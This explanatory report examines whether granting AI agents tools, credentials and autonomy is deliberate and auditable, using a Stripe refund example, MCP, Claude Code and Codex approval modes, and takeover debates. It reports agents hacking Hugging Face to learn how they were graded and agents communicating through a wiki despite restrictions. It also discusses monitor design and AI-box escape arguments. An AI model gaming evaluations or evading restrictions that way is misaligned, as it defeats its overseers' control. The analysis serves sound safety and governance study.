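# Is connecting an AI model to real-world systems a deliberate, auditable decision in practice?

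## What does it take for a model's output to become an action?

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the model and lets it take a series of actions towards a goal. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and deploy code, edit files, send email and make payments. The model can affect the world only through the systems people connect it to, and each connection requires a person or a setting to supply a tool, a login and permission to use them. Anyone who hopes to control AI by controlling its connections therefore needs to know whether people weigh and record them, or whether access builds up through default settings, old logins and convenience.

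A language model takes in text and produces text. If it writes "I have refunded your £25" and nothing else happens, the customer gets no money. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer guide to the company's Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". The model can write a tool call, which is structured text asking for a named action with stated details. The program around the model, called the agent software, picks out the tool call and either carries it out or refuses.

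### A £25 refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent and takes card payments through Stripe. A customer writes that a £25 lamp arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

1. The agent software sends the model the customer's message along with a list of tools. Each entry on the list gives a name, a description and the inputs the tool expects.
2. The model writes a tool call. As Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows, this is a short block of text with a tool name, an identifier and a set of inputs. Here the name might be `create_refund` and the inputs the reference number of the original charge and the amount, 2500, because Stripe counts in pence. No money has moved.
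3. The agent software checks the call. Does a tool of that name exist? Do the inputs have the right form? Does the charge belong to this customer, and is £25 within the shop's limit for refunds? The last two checks happen only if somebody at the shop wrote them.
4. The software sends the request to Stripe and attaches a credential: a key, token or login that makes another system accept the agent's requests. The model need never see it.
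5. Stripe checks that the key is valid and that its permissions cover the request. It also checks the sum, since Stripe's *Create a refund* specifies an error for any attempt to refund more than remains on the charge. If everything passes, the money goes back to the card the customer paid with.
6. The software hands the result to the model as more text, and the model writes either a reply to the customer or another tool call.

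The actuation boundary is the point at which a model's output becomes an action in another system. In this example, this happens when Stripe accepts the request in step 5. The Agent Stack's *Execution Surfaces, Identity, and Approval Boundaries*, a newsletter piece for people who build agents, makes the same distinction between calculating a refund and issuing it. The model might decline to write the tool call, but once it has written one, only the agent software and the payment system can stop the call.

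Anthropic runs the model's web searches, page fetches and some of its code on its own servers, not in the shop's program. The shop's program usually sees these tool calls only after they have run, so a check there would usually be too late to stop them.

### What counts as an actuator

In engineering, an actuator is the part that turns a control signal into movement, such as a motor or a valve. The word is also useful for anything through which a model's output changes something outside the conversation, such as Stripe's refund interface, an email account, a command line or a robot arm. This wider sense doesn't include a person who reads a model's advice and decides to follow it.

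Some writers use the word only for physical devices. The Agent Stack does so because an action like unlocking a door or moving a robot may be hard to reverse, unsafe to retry or impossible to make good afterwards. The stakes do differ, but the line is blurry. The same piece lists database migrations among the hard-to-reverse operations, and an email can't be taken back once a customer has read it. This report uses one word for both because the question of how the agent came to have access is the same for a door lock as for a payment system.

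*When the Machine Starts to Act*, an essay by a contributor to the journal *Minds and Machines*, narrows the field differently, with four criteria for when output stops being advice: the system can change something outside itself, it chooses the means, the consequences would be hard to undo, and the action matters for people, rights or institutions. A £25 refund easily meets the first and arguably fails the last two. But a connection that allows a £25 refund may also allow a £2,500 one, so the size of a typical action is a poor guide to how much access someone has granted. The first criterion is enough to decide what counts as an actuator.

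### Five grants behind one refund

A grant is any act or setting that gives an agent a tool or a credential, or lets it act without approval. The refund needed all three. It also depended on the credential's scope and the environment the agent ran in. People often decide those two separately, so each is best counted as its own grant.

The shop's developer can write the `create_refund` tool by hand, as most developers do, or plug in a ready-made set of tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents the standard as a way to avoid building a custom connection for each new data source, and MCP's documentation compares it to a USB-C port. A company such as Stripe runs an MCP server, a program that offers a list of tools. The agent software fetches the list,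 gives it to the model and sends the model's tool calls to the server. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

Connecting a server makes its whole list of tools available at once. One tool on Stripe's server, `stripe_api_write`, can create refunds, issue coupons and cancel subscriptions (Stripe, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*). The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), also allows the list to change after the connection. It says that applications "should" show users which tools the model has and that a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call. Both are recommendations, since technical standards use "must" for requirements.

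An agent can get its credential in two ways. Stripe will issue a separate key for the agent, or a member of staff can log in and authorise the agent to act on their behalf. The second route gives the agent inherited access, which is access it has because it runs under the account of a person or an existing program. Stripe lets the user limit the permissions during authorisation, so the agent need not inherit all of them. An agent can also inherit access without this authorisation step. When an MCP server runs as a program on the user's own machine, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) tells developers to have it take credentials "from the environment", meaning from whatever keys the surrounding system already makes available to it. The server may be able to use a key that somebody put there a year ago for a different program, in which case nobody ever issues a credential specifically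 to the agent.

Scope is the set of actions and data that a grant covers. Security engineers work from the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its task needs. Every new Stripe account comes with a secret key, and Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that anyone or anything holding it can do whatever the account can do. A restricted key starts with no permissions, and its creator chooses none, read or write access for each kind of data. Stripe recommends restricted keys for agents and set a deadline of 30 November 2026 for moving its MCP server's users off unrestricted keys.

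Even careful people find that a single permission can cover several different actions, though. In Stripe's *API permissions reference*, one permission covers changing or cancelling a refund and also capturing a charge, which means collecting a payment that a customer's bank has already authorised. A permission that can only be set to none, read or write also can't include a limit such as "up to £25". One approach Stripe suggests is to start with broad permissions in a test account and remove those the program turns out not to use. This achieves least privilege only if somebody goes back and removes the unused permissions.

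A limit on amounts belongs instead to the autonomy level, meaning how much an agent may do before a person must approve. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes a default rule that a designated reviewer must approve any refund an agent requests with its own key. Administrators can edit or delete the rule. If one of them limits it to refunds above £50, the £25 refund goes through without anyone looking at it, so the edit grants the agent authority just as issuing the key did. When an agent works under a staff login, the user confirms the refund in the Stripe dashboard, and the agent software may also have its own approval setting.

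Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh* that identity systems control who may act but not whether a specific action should run. Fatmi is promoting a product that would fill this gap, but the point is correct about keys. It is less true of payment systems, because Stripe's approval rules require a decision on each refund as long as an administrator keeps them switched on.

The environment is where the agent runs and what it can reach from there. Stripe keeps a test environment, the sandbox, separate from live mode, and each has its own keys. Stripe's *API keys* explains that refunds are simulated in the sandbox but move real money in live mode. Changing the key can therefore make a simulated refund real, even if the model, tool and code stay the same. An agent on an isolated test server can reach little, but on a developer's laptop the same agent may find saved logins, private files and an open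 network connection. Moving it from the server to the laptop widens its access without anyone changing a permission.

These grants can come at different times and from different people. The following history of the shop is invented, but Stripe's system allows every step.

| Month | Who | What they do | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Developer | Connects Stripe's MCP server so that the agent can look up payments | Tool |
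| March | Developer | Creates a test key with broad write access, to get the prototype working | Credential, scope |
| May | Operations manager | Has the same permissions copied to a live key for the launch | Credential, scope, environment |
| August | Administrator | Limits the refund-approval rule to sums above £50, because the queue is long | Autonomy level |

Nobody in the table decided to let an agent refund customers unsupervised. The developer wanted lookups, the manager wanted to launch and the administrator wanted a shorter queue. Each choice was reasonable on its own, but together they gave the agent the power to issue refunds. Real deployments can involve more parties. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists users, host applications, MCP clients and servers, the servers that issue authorisations, and the databases and services behind them, often spread across several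 organisations.

### When a grant is deliberate, and when it is auditable

A grant is deliberate if an identified person with authority chose it before it took effect, knowing what the agent would then be able to do. A tool that appears because a supplier updated its server fails this test, since no identified person at the shop chose it. A grant made by a support worker who pastes in the owner's key also fails, because the worker lacks the authority. A manager who discovers the agent's access after an incident and lets it stand has ratified the access, which has some value, but did not choose it beforehand.

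The condition about knowledge matters most and is the easiest to dispute. The person must know what kinds of action the agent can now take, on which data and up to what limit, including anything earlier grants already allowed. They need not foresee every tool call the model will write, since no one can. By that standard, the administrator's change in August passes only if she knew that the agent held a live key with write access. If she thought she was adjusting a queue for human staff, it fails, however carefully she thought about the £50.

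A grant is auditable if an outsider, such as an auditor, a regulator or the next manager, can later establish who granted what, when, on what assessment, and whether it still holds. A record of the agent's actions is not enough to establish this. *When the Machine Starts to Act* calls for people to be able to reconstruct what the user requested, which tool the system selected, which permission it used and what changed. Those details describe the refund, but the payment log may not show who gave the agent the permission, or on what assessment.

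It can be hard to establish whether a grant of access still holds. A staff login to Stripe's MCP server lapses 14 days after the user authorises it, so an older authorisation is valid only if someone has renewed it. Stripe also offers agent keys for persistent access, and an outsider has to find out whether anyone has revoked the key or changed its permissions since it was issued.

A grant of access can be deliberate but not auditable, or the reverse. An owner may spend a week considering whether to let an agent issue refunds, decide sensibly and write nothing down. A large company may have a dated, signed form for the same grant, with a risk assessment copied from the previous project, even though the person who signed it never knew the agent could issue refunds.

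## Who argues that people decide what AI controls, and what must be true for the argument to work?

Several well-known sceptics about AI takeover rest their case on grants like the shop's. A model controls only what people hand over, they point out, and people can decline to hand things over. The argument comes to roughly this:

1. A model acts only through channels, such as a tool, a login, a motor or a person who does what it suggests.
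2. People open each channel.
3. Whoever opens a channel weighs the decision.
4. So people can withhold any channel that would be dangerous to open.

The claims that a model needs channels and that people open them are about causes, and they could be true even if everyone involved was barely paying attention. The £25 refund, for example, can be traced back to a developer who connected a server and a manager who had permissions copied to a live key. But the claim that somebody weighs each decision is about deliberation, and tracing causes can't establish what those people knew and considered at the time.

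The word "can" in the conclusion is ambiguous. It may mean only that the agent could not have issued refunds if the manager had left the key alone. The causal claims support this reading, but something similar is true of almost any accident involving a machine. The conclusion is reassuring only if it means that somebody would notice a dangerous grant of access and refuse it. That requires deliberation and people who are in a position to refuse.

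The argument also has a logical gap. Even if people opened every channel, it doesn't follow that anyone chose the whole set, just as a potluck dinner may have no planned menu. The shop's unsupervised refunds came about this way.

### Mueller on the human behind the machine

Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who studies internet governance, argued in a 2023 post for the Internet Governance Project that humans, not AI, decide which tasks AI performs. He was responding to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had asked what will happen once machines outsmart people at all tasks.

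Mueller argues that a machine can pursue only the objectives people give it, because only living things have values or purposes. He also argues that computers depend on people for energy, materials and code, and that they have an off switch. A machine could escape this dependence only by learning to build and replicate what it runs on, and Mueller thinks programs are no closer to that than they were in 1950.

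A reader can disagree with Mueller about whether machines have purposes and still accept that access matters. A model with no connections can do nothing, even if its goals are hostile. But if a model writes faulty tool calls and the software attaches an unrestricted key, those calls can empty a shop's account even though the model has no goals. The off switch is less reassuring, because it helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and a refund takes seconds.

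Mueller applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. Even when nobody approves an individual strike, people built the weapon and wrote its target profile, so he holds them responsible for whom it kills. He seems right about responsibility, but we often hold people responsible for things they failed to think about, so their responsibility doesn't show that anyone weighed the decision.

The more serious difficulty comes from Mueller's own account of control, which has three levels. In first-order control, a single entity pursues its purpose, like a missile homing in on the target its user designated. In second-order control, many actors pursue their own purposes, and their interactions produce prices, laws and bureaucracies. In third-order control, people use public policy to try to change those results. Mueller treats AI as a recent example of second-order control, which he describes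 as human control that is "not in the direct control of any one of us".

This undoes much of what his reply to Tegmark seemed to offer. Nobody sets the market price of bread, although every purchase is a choice. The access that agents hold across a company or an economy could likewise result from thousands of choices without anyone having chosen the total. People can at least see a market price and react to it. In August, the shop had no comparable figure to show the administrator how much the agent could already do.

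Mueller's position is consistent, because "humans decide" can be true of people in general, as opposed to machines, even when no particular person decided how much access agents have in total. This doesn't help anyone worried about the total. His remedy would presumably be public policy, but he calls that form of control "very indirect", and it starts only when enough people find an outcome undesirable. They would first have to be able to find out what access agents have.

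### Lee on supervising agents like employees

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a more practical case in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a 2025 piece in the newsletter Understanding AI. He suggests that we "just not cede that much power" to agents, and let them do routine work while people make the larger decisions. Organisations already delegate to employees who may have their own agendas, limiting which doors and files each person can open and reviewing important work.

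Lee thinks some of these methods will work better on agents than on people. An employee does many different tasks in a week, so tight limits on access interfere with the work. A company can run a separate copy of an agent for each task, in an isolated virtual machine with only the files that task needs. If the result is bad, the company can delete the copy and try again.

Lee relies on review when the work eventually has to leave the isolated machine. Many software teams track every change so that they can reverse it, run automated tests, have an experienced developer read the code, and release it to perhaps one percent of users first. He finds the same sequence of proposal, review and execution in factory construction, court filings and clinical studies. An agent might one day draw up a factory blueprint in five minutes, but the factory would still take months or years to build, so a month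 of checking would add little delay. He also expects human reviewers to stay useful however clever the agent is, because they know things about customers, politics and their own priorities that the agent hasn't been told.

Lee's experience counts against the claim that people who open a channel weigh the decision. He was testing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for permission before running potentially harmful commands. He often didn't understand what a command was for, and approving them soon became annoying, so he gave the agent blanket permission for many common ones. He is one user, working on his own computer rather than a bank's, but he was writing about coding agents at the time and had more reason than most people to pay attention.

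Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, would not blame Lee for this. They argue that developers leave oversight almost entirely to users, telling them to review and double-check but giving them almost none of the means to do it well. They add that long use of automation wears down the critical skills that overseers need. Their position paper draws on research into automation in other fields, so it explains why Lee's reaction might be common but doesn't measure how common it is.

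Lee had the authority to give blanket permission, and he chose to give it before it took effect. But if he still didn't understand what some of the commands could do, he lacked the knowledge that a deliberate grant requires. He doesn't defend the approvals, and instead bases his argument on two other safeguards: Claude Code had access only to files in the directory where it was working, and other coding agents ran in virtual machines. Someone at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google designed those limits and may have considered them carefully. The directory limit protects Lee only if it applies to the commands he approved in advance as well as to the agent's file edits.

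Narrowing the claim in this way is reasonable and probably improves it. The argument no longer requires users to assess every action, as long as a competent designer has assessed the environment and nobody loosens its restrictions afterwards. That is easier to check than the broader claim that "people decide what AI controls".

The argument fits some work much better than other work. People can review code and blueprints before using them, but a support agent needs access to live systems to do its job, such as issuing refunds. Payments, emails and database deletions don't happen at the speed of the physical world, although Lee says that execution "almost always" does.

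Lee's argument also assumes a limit on what AI will be able to do. One reader commented that isolation works only if the model can't hack its way out, and human approval works only if the model can't talk people into bad plans. Lee says in his last sentence that he doesn't really believe in fast takeoffs or superintelligence. As the reader pointed out, it would have been better to say so at the start.

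### Narayanan and Kapoor on AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed argument that people decide what AI controls. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and argue that this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject the idea that technology determines its own future. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and controlling AI to take up a growing share of everyone's job. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan predicts that most tasks will eventually consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control, a change he compares to the industrial revolution.

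They don't mean that a person should approve each action. They consider this an extreme form of oversight that, in most settings, either leads reviewers to approve actions without properly checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They expect people to invent better methods and to have time to do so, because laws, safety concerns and the difficulty of reorganising a business all slow adoption. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still emphasise that human and organisational change sets the pace of adoption. They now also say that institutions need serious reform, and criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

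Slow adoption gives people time to consider whether to connect AI to a system, but doesn't ensure that they do. An economy might take thirty years to reorganise around AI agents even if each developer takes only ten minutes to connect one.

Events in 2026 moved Kapoor and Narayanan some way towards this worry. Hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them on an evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They also think that controlling more capable agents is not a solved problem, and that companies need to change internally so that staff use existing methods.

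If they are right about the known methods, OpenAI could have withheld the channel but didn't. In that case, the incident supports the claim that people can keep channels closed, but it is evidence against assuming that they will.

Kapoor and Narayanan also mention other OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions on doing so. This is a problem for the claim that people open each channel, because nobody gave the agents this one. The claim would have to become "people open each channel or fail to close it", and people can't deliberate about a channel they don't know exists.

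### The reply from competition

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues accept that people hand over access, and this is one of their fears. AI systems, they write, "will not need to plot for influence if it is freely handed over". As agents become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries might have to deploy them widely and cut back on expensive human checking, or lose to rivals that do.

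An invented calculation shows how this works. Suppose the shop's staff check 200 refunds a day, at two minutes each and £15 an hour. The checks cost £100 a day. If they catch one mistaken £25 refund in every hundred, they save £50, so the shop loses £50 a day by checking. A rival that skips the checks can charge slightly less. But the agent might one day wrongly refund 2,000 orders in an afternoon, costing the shop £50,000. Checking pays for itself only if it would prevent such a loss at least once every 1,000 days, and the owner has no good way to estimate how often it would do so.

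The owner in this example carefully weighs the decision, and perhaps even writes it down, before removing the check. So competitive pressure is a problem even if every grant of control is deliberate, because it affects the choices people make after thinking carefully. She also doesn't count losses that fall on other people.

Lee quotes this passage from Bengio and Hinton and replies that banks, hospitals and aircraft makers could already be much more productive if they cut back on oversight. They don't, because the penalties and damage to their reputation from a serious mistake would outweigh the gain in speed. He expects agents to push some of them to take more risk, but he doesn't expect them to abandon human review. This is a good answer for industries where regulators and courts punish mistakes heavily, but a poor one for the video game startup that, in Lee's example, might skip code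 review altogether.

The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Lee's firms are cautious partly because of the law, and Bengio and colleagues want the law to do more. They ask governments to be ready to restrict the autonomy of exceptionally capable systems in key social roles and to mandate access controls. They also want developers to make safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Access controls only work if people can withhold access, but Bengio and colleagues argue that a firm acting alone may be unable to afford to withhold it.

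### The reply that a person can be the channel

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute the argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first answer that developers won't keep it in a box, because an AI that can read your email and browse the web makes more money than one that can't. They also say that small companies connect each new model to every tool they can find.

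Yudkowsky and Soares's second answer is that a box wouldn't work. Suppose a superintelligent AI may talk to only one person, Alice, who carries out its advice in the hope of producing new technology. If the technology is beyond anything humans could invent, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, and the AI will be acting on the world through her. This argument doesn't depend on the AI trying to manipulate Alice, though they think a sufficiently smart AI could. They say people often mistake it for a claim about manipulation. An AI with no effect on the world is safe but useless, and they think that letting it have useful effects gives up the safety.

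The argument that a person who follows advice isn't an actuator assumes that the person understands enough to decide whether to follow the advice. An employee who reads "refund £25 for the cracked lamp" and looks at a photo of the lamp can judge the advice. Alice can't work out the purpose of the machine she is assembling, so the only way she can refuse is to refuse every instruction.

This reply is too all-or-nothing for the systems companies connect today. An agent that can look up payments but not change them is useful, and it can do less damage than one with an unrestricted key. For an AI much smarter than its users, the disagreement is about whether people can check what it proposes. Lee expects decision-makers to insist on proposals that humans can understand. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to checking a machine from an advanced alien race that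 has a strong incentive to trick you. Testing can partly substitute for understanding, since doctors prescribe drugs that passed trials even when nobody fully understands how they work, but a trial is much weaker evidence when the thing being tested was built to pass it.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about rapid AI progress, also thinks the argument fails for advanced AI. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment (training AI to behave in line with human values and expectations).

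The two camps agree more about current systems. In a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they say that current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none of them enough power to cause a catastrophe. The *AI 2027* camp expects controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful. Both camps want people to be careful about what they connect to current AI, but neither has shown that people are careful in practice.

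### Facts that would decide between them

Some of this turns on forecasts about superintelligence that nobody can check yet. The part about present-day agents turns on questions that evidence can answer:

- **How much can an agent do under settings that nobody has changed?** If the defaults are narrow, somebody has to act before an agent gets wide access. If they are broad, the supplier has made the choice, and the user may not know there was one.
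- **Do people weigh the approvals they are asked for?** Lee's habit matters much more if most users share it.
- **Does anyone in a company see all of an agent's access before it goes live?** This is the test of whether Mueller's second-order control leaves the total undecided.
- **When an agent causes harm, how did it get the access?** A considered grant that turned out badly would leave the argument standing. An old login, or a gap nobody knew about, would count against it.
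- **Where mistakes are expensive, do organisations keep their checks as agents get cheaper?** Lee predicts that they mostly will. Bengio and colleagues fear that rivals will force them to stop.
- **Do isolation and limited access hold when a capable model tries to get round them?** Lee's case needs them to, and so does any plan that treats the connection as the place to stop an AI.

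## What can agent products do before anyone changes a setting?

By default, Claude Code can now edit a developer's project files, run commands, install the packages the project lists and push code to the project's shared repository without asking her. Until August 2026, it normally asked for permission before every file change and every command. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also edits files and runs commands without asking, but by default it can change little outside the project folder and its commands can't reach the internet.

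### What Claude Code and Codex do unasked

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several permission modes for Claude Code. Most sessions now start in auto mode unless somebody has chosen otherwise. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. In Manual mode, the agent can read files but asks the user before most edits, commands and network requests.

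In auto mode, the software deals with a proposed action in three steps:

1. It looks for a saved rule that matches. A deny rule stops the action, an ask rule brings up an approval prompt, and an allow-rule usually lets the action run. The software sets aside allow-rules broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one covering every Python command.
2. If no rule matches, it lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from some protected ones.
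3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most commands and calls to outside tools.

The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that otherwise the agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, or a hostile web page could feed it instructions.

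Anthropic also writes the rules that the classifier applies. By November 2026, it listed more than forty kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default, such as deploying to live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk and overwriting a repository's history. The shorter list of permitted actions includes reading `.env`, a file where developers often keep keys, and sending a key to the service it belongs to. If the shop's developer keeps the live Stripe key there, the agent can send it to Stripe without asking anyone. Whether the agent could then issue a refund depends on whether the classifier treats the refund as something she requested.

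She can also set limits in the conversation. If she tells the agent to wait for her review before deploying, the classifier will block a deployment until she lifts the restriction. But the software doesn't save this as a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation each time it checks an action, so the restriction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

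OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in June 2026, describes two separate controls in Codex. A sandbox, enforced by the computer's operating system, limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. An approval policy determines when the agent must ask for permission. In a folder with version control, where developers can see and undo changes, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files and run commands freely within the project, but having it ask before changing anything elsewhere or using the network. In other folders, it recommends read-only access.

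Under these settings, Codex could change the shop's refund code but would have to ask before running a command that contacts Stripe. The cloud version also removes any configured secrets before the agent starts work.

| | Runs unasked | Needs a person's approval | How to switch approval off | What an administrator can fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (the usual default) | Reads, project edits, and whatever the classifier allows | Actions under an ask rule, the first read outside the project, and actions after repeated blocks | Already off for routine actions; bypass mode also removes the classifier | The starting mode, or a ban on auto mode |
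| Claude Code, Manual mode (the old default) | Reads | Most edits, commands and network requests | Switch modes, or save allow-rules | The starting mode |
| Codex on the user's own computer | Edits and commands inside the project, without network access | Changes elsewhere and network access | Set approval to "never", which keeps the sandbox, or choose full access, which removes it | Which sandbox modes and reviewers users may choose |

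Both products make it easy to skip approvals. In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab switches between modes, and no confirmation appears when the user reaches auto mode. A prompt about a command can also include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a developer can approve one command and give up approving the rest of the session's commands with the same keypress. The first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project, the user can choose to allow all such reads from then on.

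OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature that lets Codex users hand approvals to a second agent. Users have to turn it on, and the second agent reviews only requests that would otherwise go to a person, such as a request to leave the sandbox. OpenAI argues, much as Anthropic does for auto mode, that people can't get much work out of a team of agents that stops every few minutes for authorisation.

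If an administrator sets Manual as Claude Code's starting mode for the whole company, developers can still switch to auto mode unless she disables it with a separate setting. The rules she sets centrally do take precedence over those that developers add, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code for Enterprise*. With Codex, an administrator can require everyone to stay inside the sandbox, as OpenAI does internally.

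### How Claude Code stopped asking

When Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026, Claude Code asked by default for approval before every file write and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this default "purposefully conservative". It made it hard to give the agent a long task and walk away, and some developers had turned off all the checks as a result. Anthropic meant auto mode to be a safer alternative for them.

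At first, using the feature required several choices. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that Anthropic offered it as a research preview on its Team plan, where an administrator had to approve it. A developer then had to enable and select it. Anthropic also recommended using it in isolated environments because the classifier could still let risky actions through.

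Over the next few months, Anthropic removed most of these steps. In May, it brought auto mode to the Pro plan for individuals. In June, customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms could switch it on (Anthropic, 2026). It became generally available on 10 July. Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* describes a stage on Amazon's platform when auto mode appeared in the list of modes without anyone enabling it, but sessions still started in Manual.

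On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode a week later. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported on 14 August that the change had taken effect. Anthropic justified the change with tests in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. It also wanted agents to work unattended for longer. It reported that Team and Enterprise users who had adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase).

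Users who had never picked a mode got auto mode and a notice, which appeared once at the top of a terminal session or as a card in the VS Code editor. Users who had saved a different default kept it, though the program might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. A default set by a Team administrator also stayed in place.

Anthropic's advice about isolation also changed. By September, its guide listed "None" as the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode, with a sandbox or container as extra defence. The company still tells users to review sensitive operations themselves, but people who don't read the guide are less likely to follow that advice, and defaults apply to them too.

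Anthropic has renamed the old default mode Manual, but its value in the settings file is still `default`, even though it is no longer the default. A developer who wants every session to start with the old behaviour therefore sets `defaultMode` to `default`.

### Where Enterprise and API customers stand

In August, Anthropic kept auto mode optional for Enterprise customers, those who pay for Claude through its programming interface (API), and users of the cloud platforms. This gave administrators time to review the change. The company said it planned to make auto mode the default for all three groups the following month and promised to notify Enterprise administrators first.

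According to Anthropic's release notes, on 25 September interactive sessions began starting in auto mode on the outside cloud platforms and for users who had turned off the program's usage reporting. On 28 September, Anthropic extended this to every plan and provider. The change takes up one line in a long list that also covers a new model, the layout of a menu and the wording of several notices.

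Enterprise and API customers now get the same default as everyone else when they use Claude Code in a terminal or in VS Code with a model that supports auto mode. Organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in Manual instead. Companies running a version from before the change keep the old default until they update.

On 29 September, Anthropic also made auto mode the starting mode for some of the runs in which a script operates Claude Code with no person present, including those on outside cloud platforms, but it reversed this on 16 October. Scripted runs with no mode set now start in Manual on every setup, and the software refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for something to approve it. So for about two and a half weeks, an unedited script could do more on some systems than it could before or afterwards.

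In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would also become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators are to get an email before it becomes the default for their organisations. In Cowork, which can carry out tasks in a browser on the user's machine, Anthropic calls the setting "Automatically approve". It is the default for new tasks on Pro, Max and Team plans. It is not the default on Enterprise plans, but members can select it unless an administrator removes it.

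An Enterprise administrator who has changed no settings since the summer may therefore have developers whose coding agent no longer asks permission before routine actions, while for other staff, Cowork still starts tasks by asking. Her settings would look the same whether she wanted this or had never thought about it.

### What else an update can change

The starting mode is only one of the defaults that matter. When Anthropic first explained how auto mode worked, the mode blocked the agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch. By November, the agent could push to any branch of the repository it was working in, including the main one, unless the branch's name marked it as a place for publishing or deployment. Anthropic had also roughly doubled the list of things auto mode blocks. A developer who learned the rules in the spring would therefore expect auto mode to block pushes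 it now allows, and to allow many actions it now blocks.

Anthropic's release notes for the autumn contain several other changes to what an agent can use:

- On 17 September, Claude Code began copying the plugins enabled on a user's claude.ai account into terminal sessions signed in to the same account, unless the user opts out. Plugins can include MCP servers, so a tool that somebody enabled for use on a website can turn up in an agent running on her laptop.
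- On 20 October, Anthropic stopped applying an administrator's list of approved MCP servers to some servers configured in another central file. The notes warn that a server the list had left out "now loads on upgrade".
- On 9 November, it exempted tool calls made by mods, which are plugins that alter how Claude Code itself behaves, from approval prompts. This applies even if the user has written a rule saying that the software must ask. Deny rules and company policy still apply.

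Many changes in the same period tightened access. For example, a project's settings files can no longer turn on the agent's connection to the Chrome browser or start a session in auto mode, so a downloaded project can't do either. I wouldn't conclude from a selection like this that access grew overall.

The changes make it harder to say that a user or administrator chose the access an agent has. A person can make a careful choice in September, write it into a rule, and find in November that the rule covers less than it did. To keep her choice up to date, she would have to read release notes that appear several times a week and work out which of the dozens of entries affect her.

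### Agents that developers build themselves

A developer who writes her own agent software starts with no approval step at all, and has to write one if she wants it.

By contrast, Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents with Claude Code's machinery, has a restrictive default. With no mode set, it refuses any call that needs approval until the developer supplies an allow-rule or code to answer the request. A developer who forgets about approvals finds out quickly because her agent fails to do something, whereas an agent she wrote from scratch would work and she might never notice. The kit's default is much better at making access a deliberate decision, although she can still set it to auto mode with one line of code.

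MCP recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call, but leaves this to whoever builds the application. A server that offers a refund tool can't detect whether the application showed anyone a prompt before calling it. In Claude Code's auto mode, users can interrupt the agent or write deny rules, but they don't normally see each call before it runs. It is debatable whether this satisfies the recommendation, and nobody is required to decide whether it does.

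Both coding agents make some use of the labels that a server attaches to its tools. Codex always asks before using a tool labelled as destructive. Claude Code asks before using one labelled as requiring user interaction, even in auto mode. These rules are sensible, but they rely on the server's author to label the tools properly. If a refund tool lacks these labels, neither rule produces a prompt, and Claude Code would normally send the call to its classifier instead.

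### Agents that act through connected accounts

Outside programming, people often give an agent access by connecting an account. Anthropic calls these links connectors. An agent's freedom to use a connected account can change while the connection stays the same.

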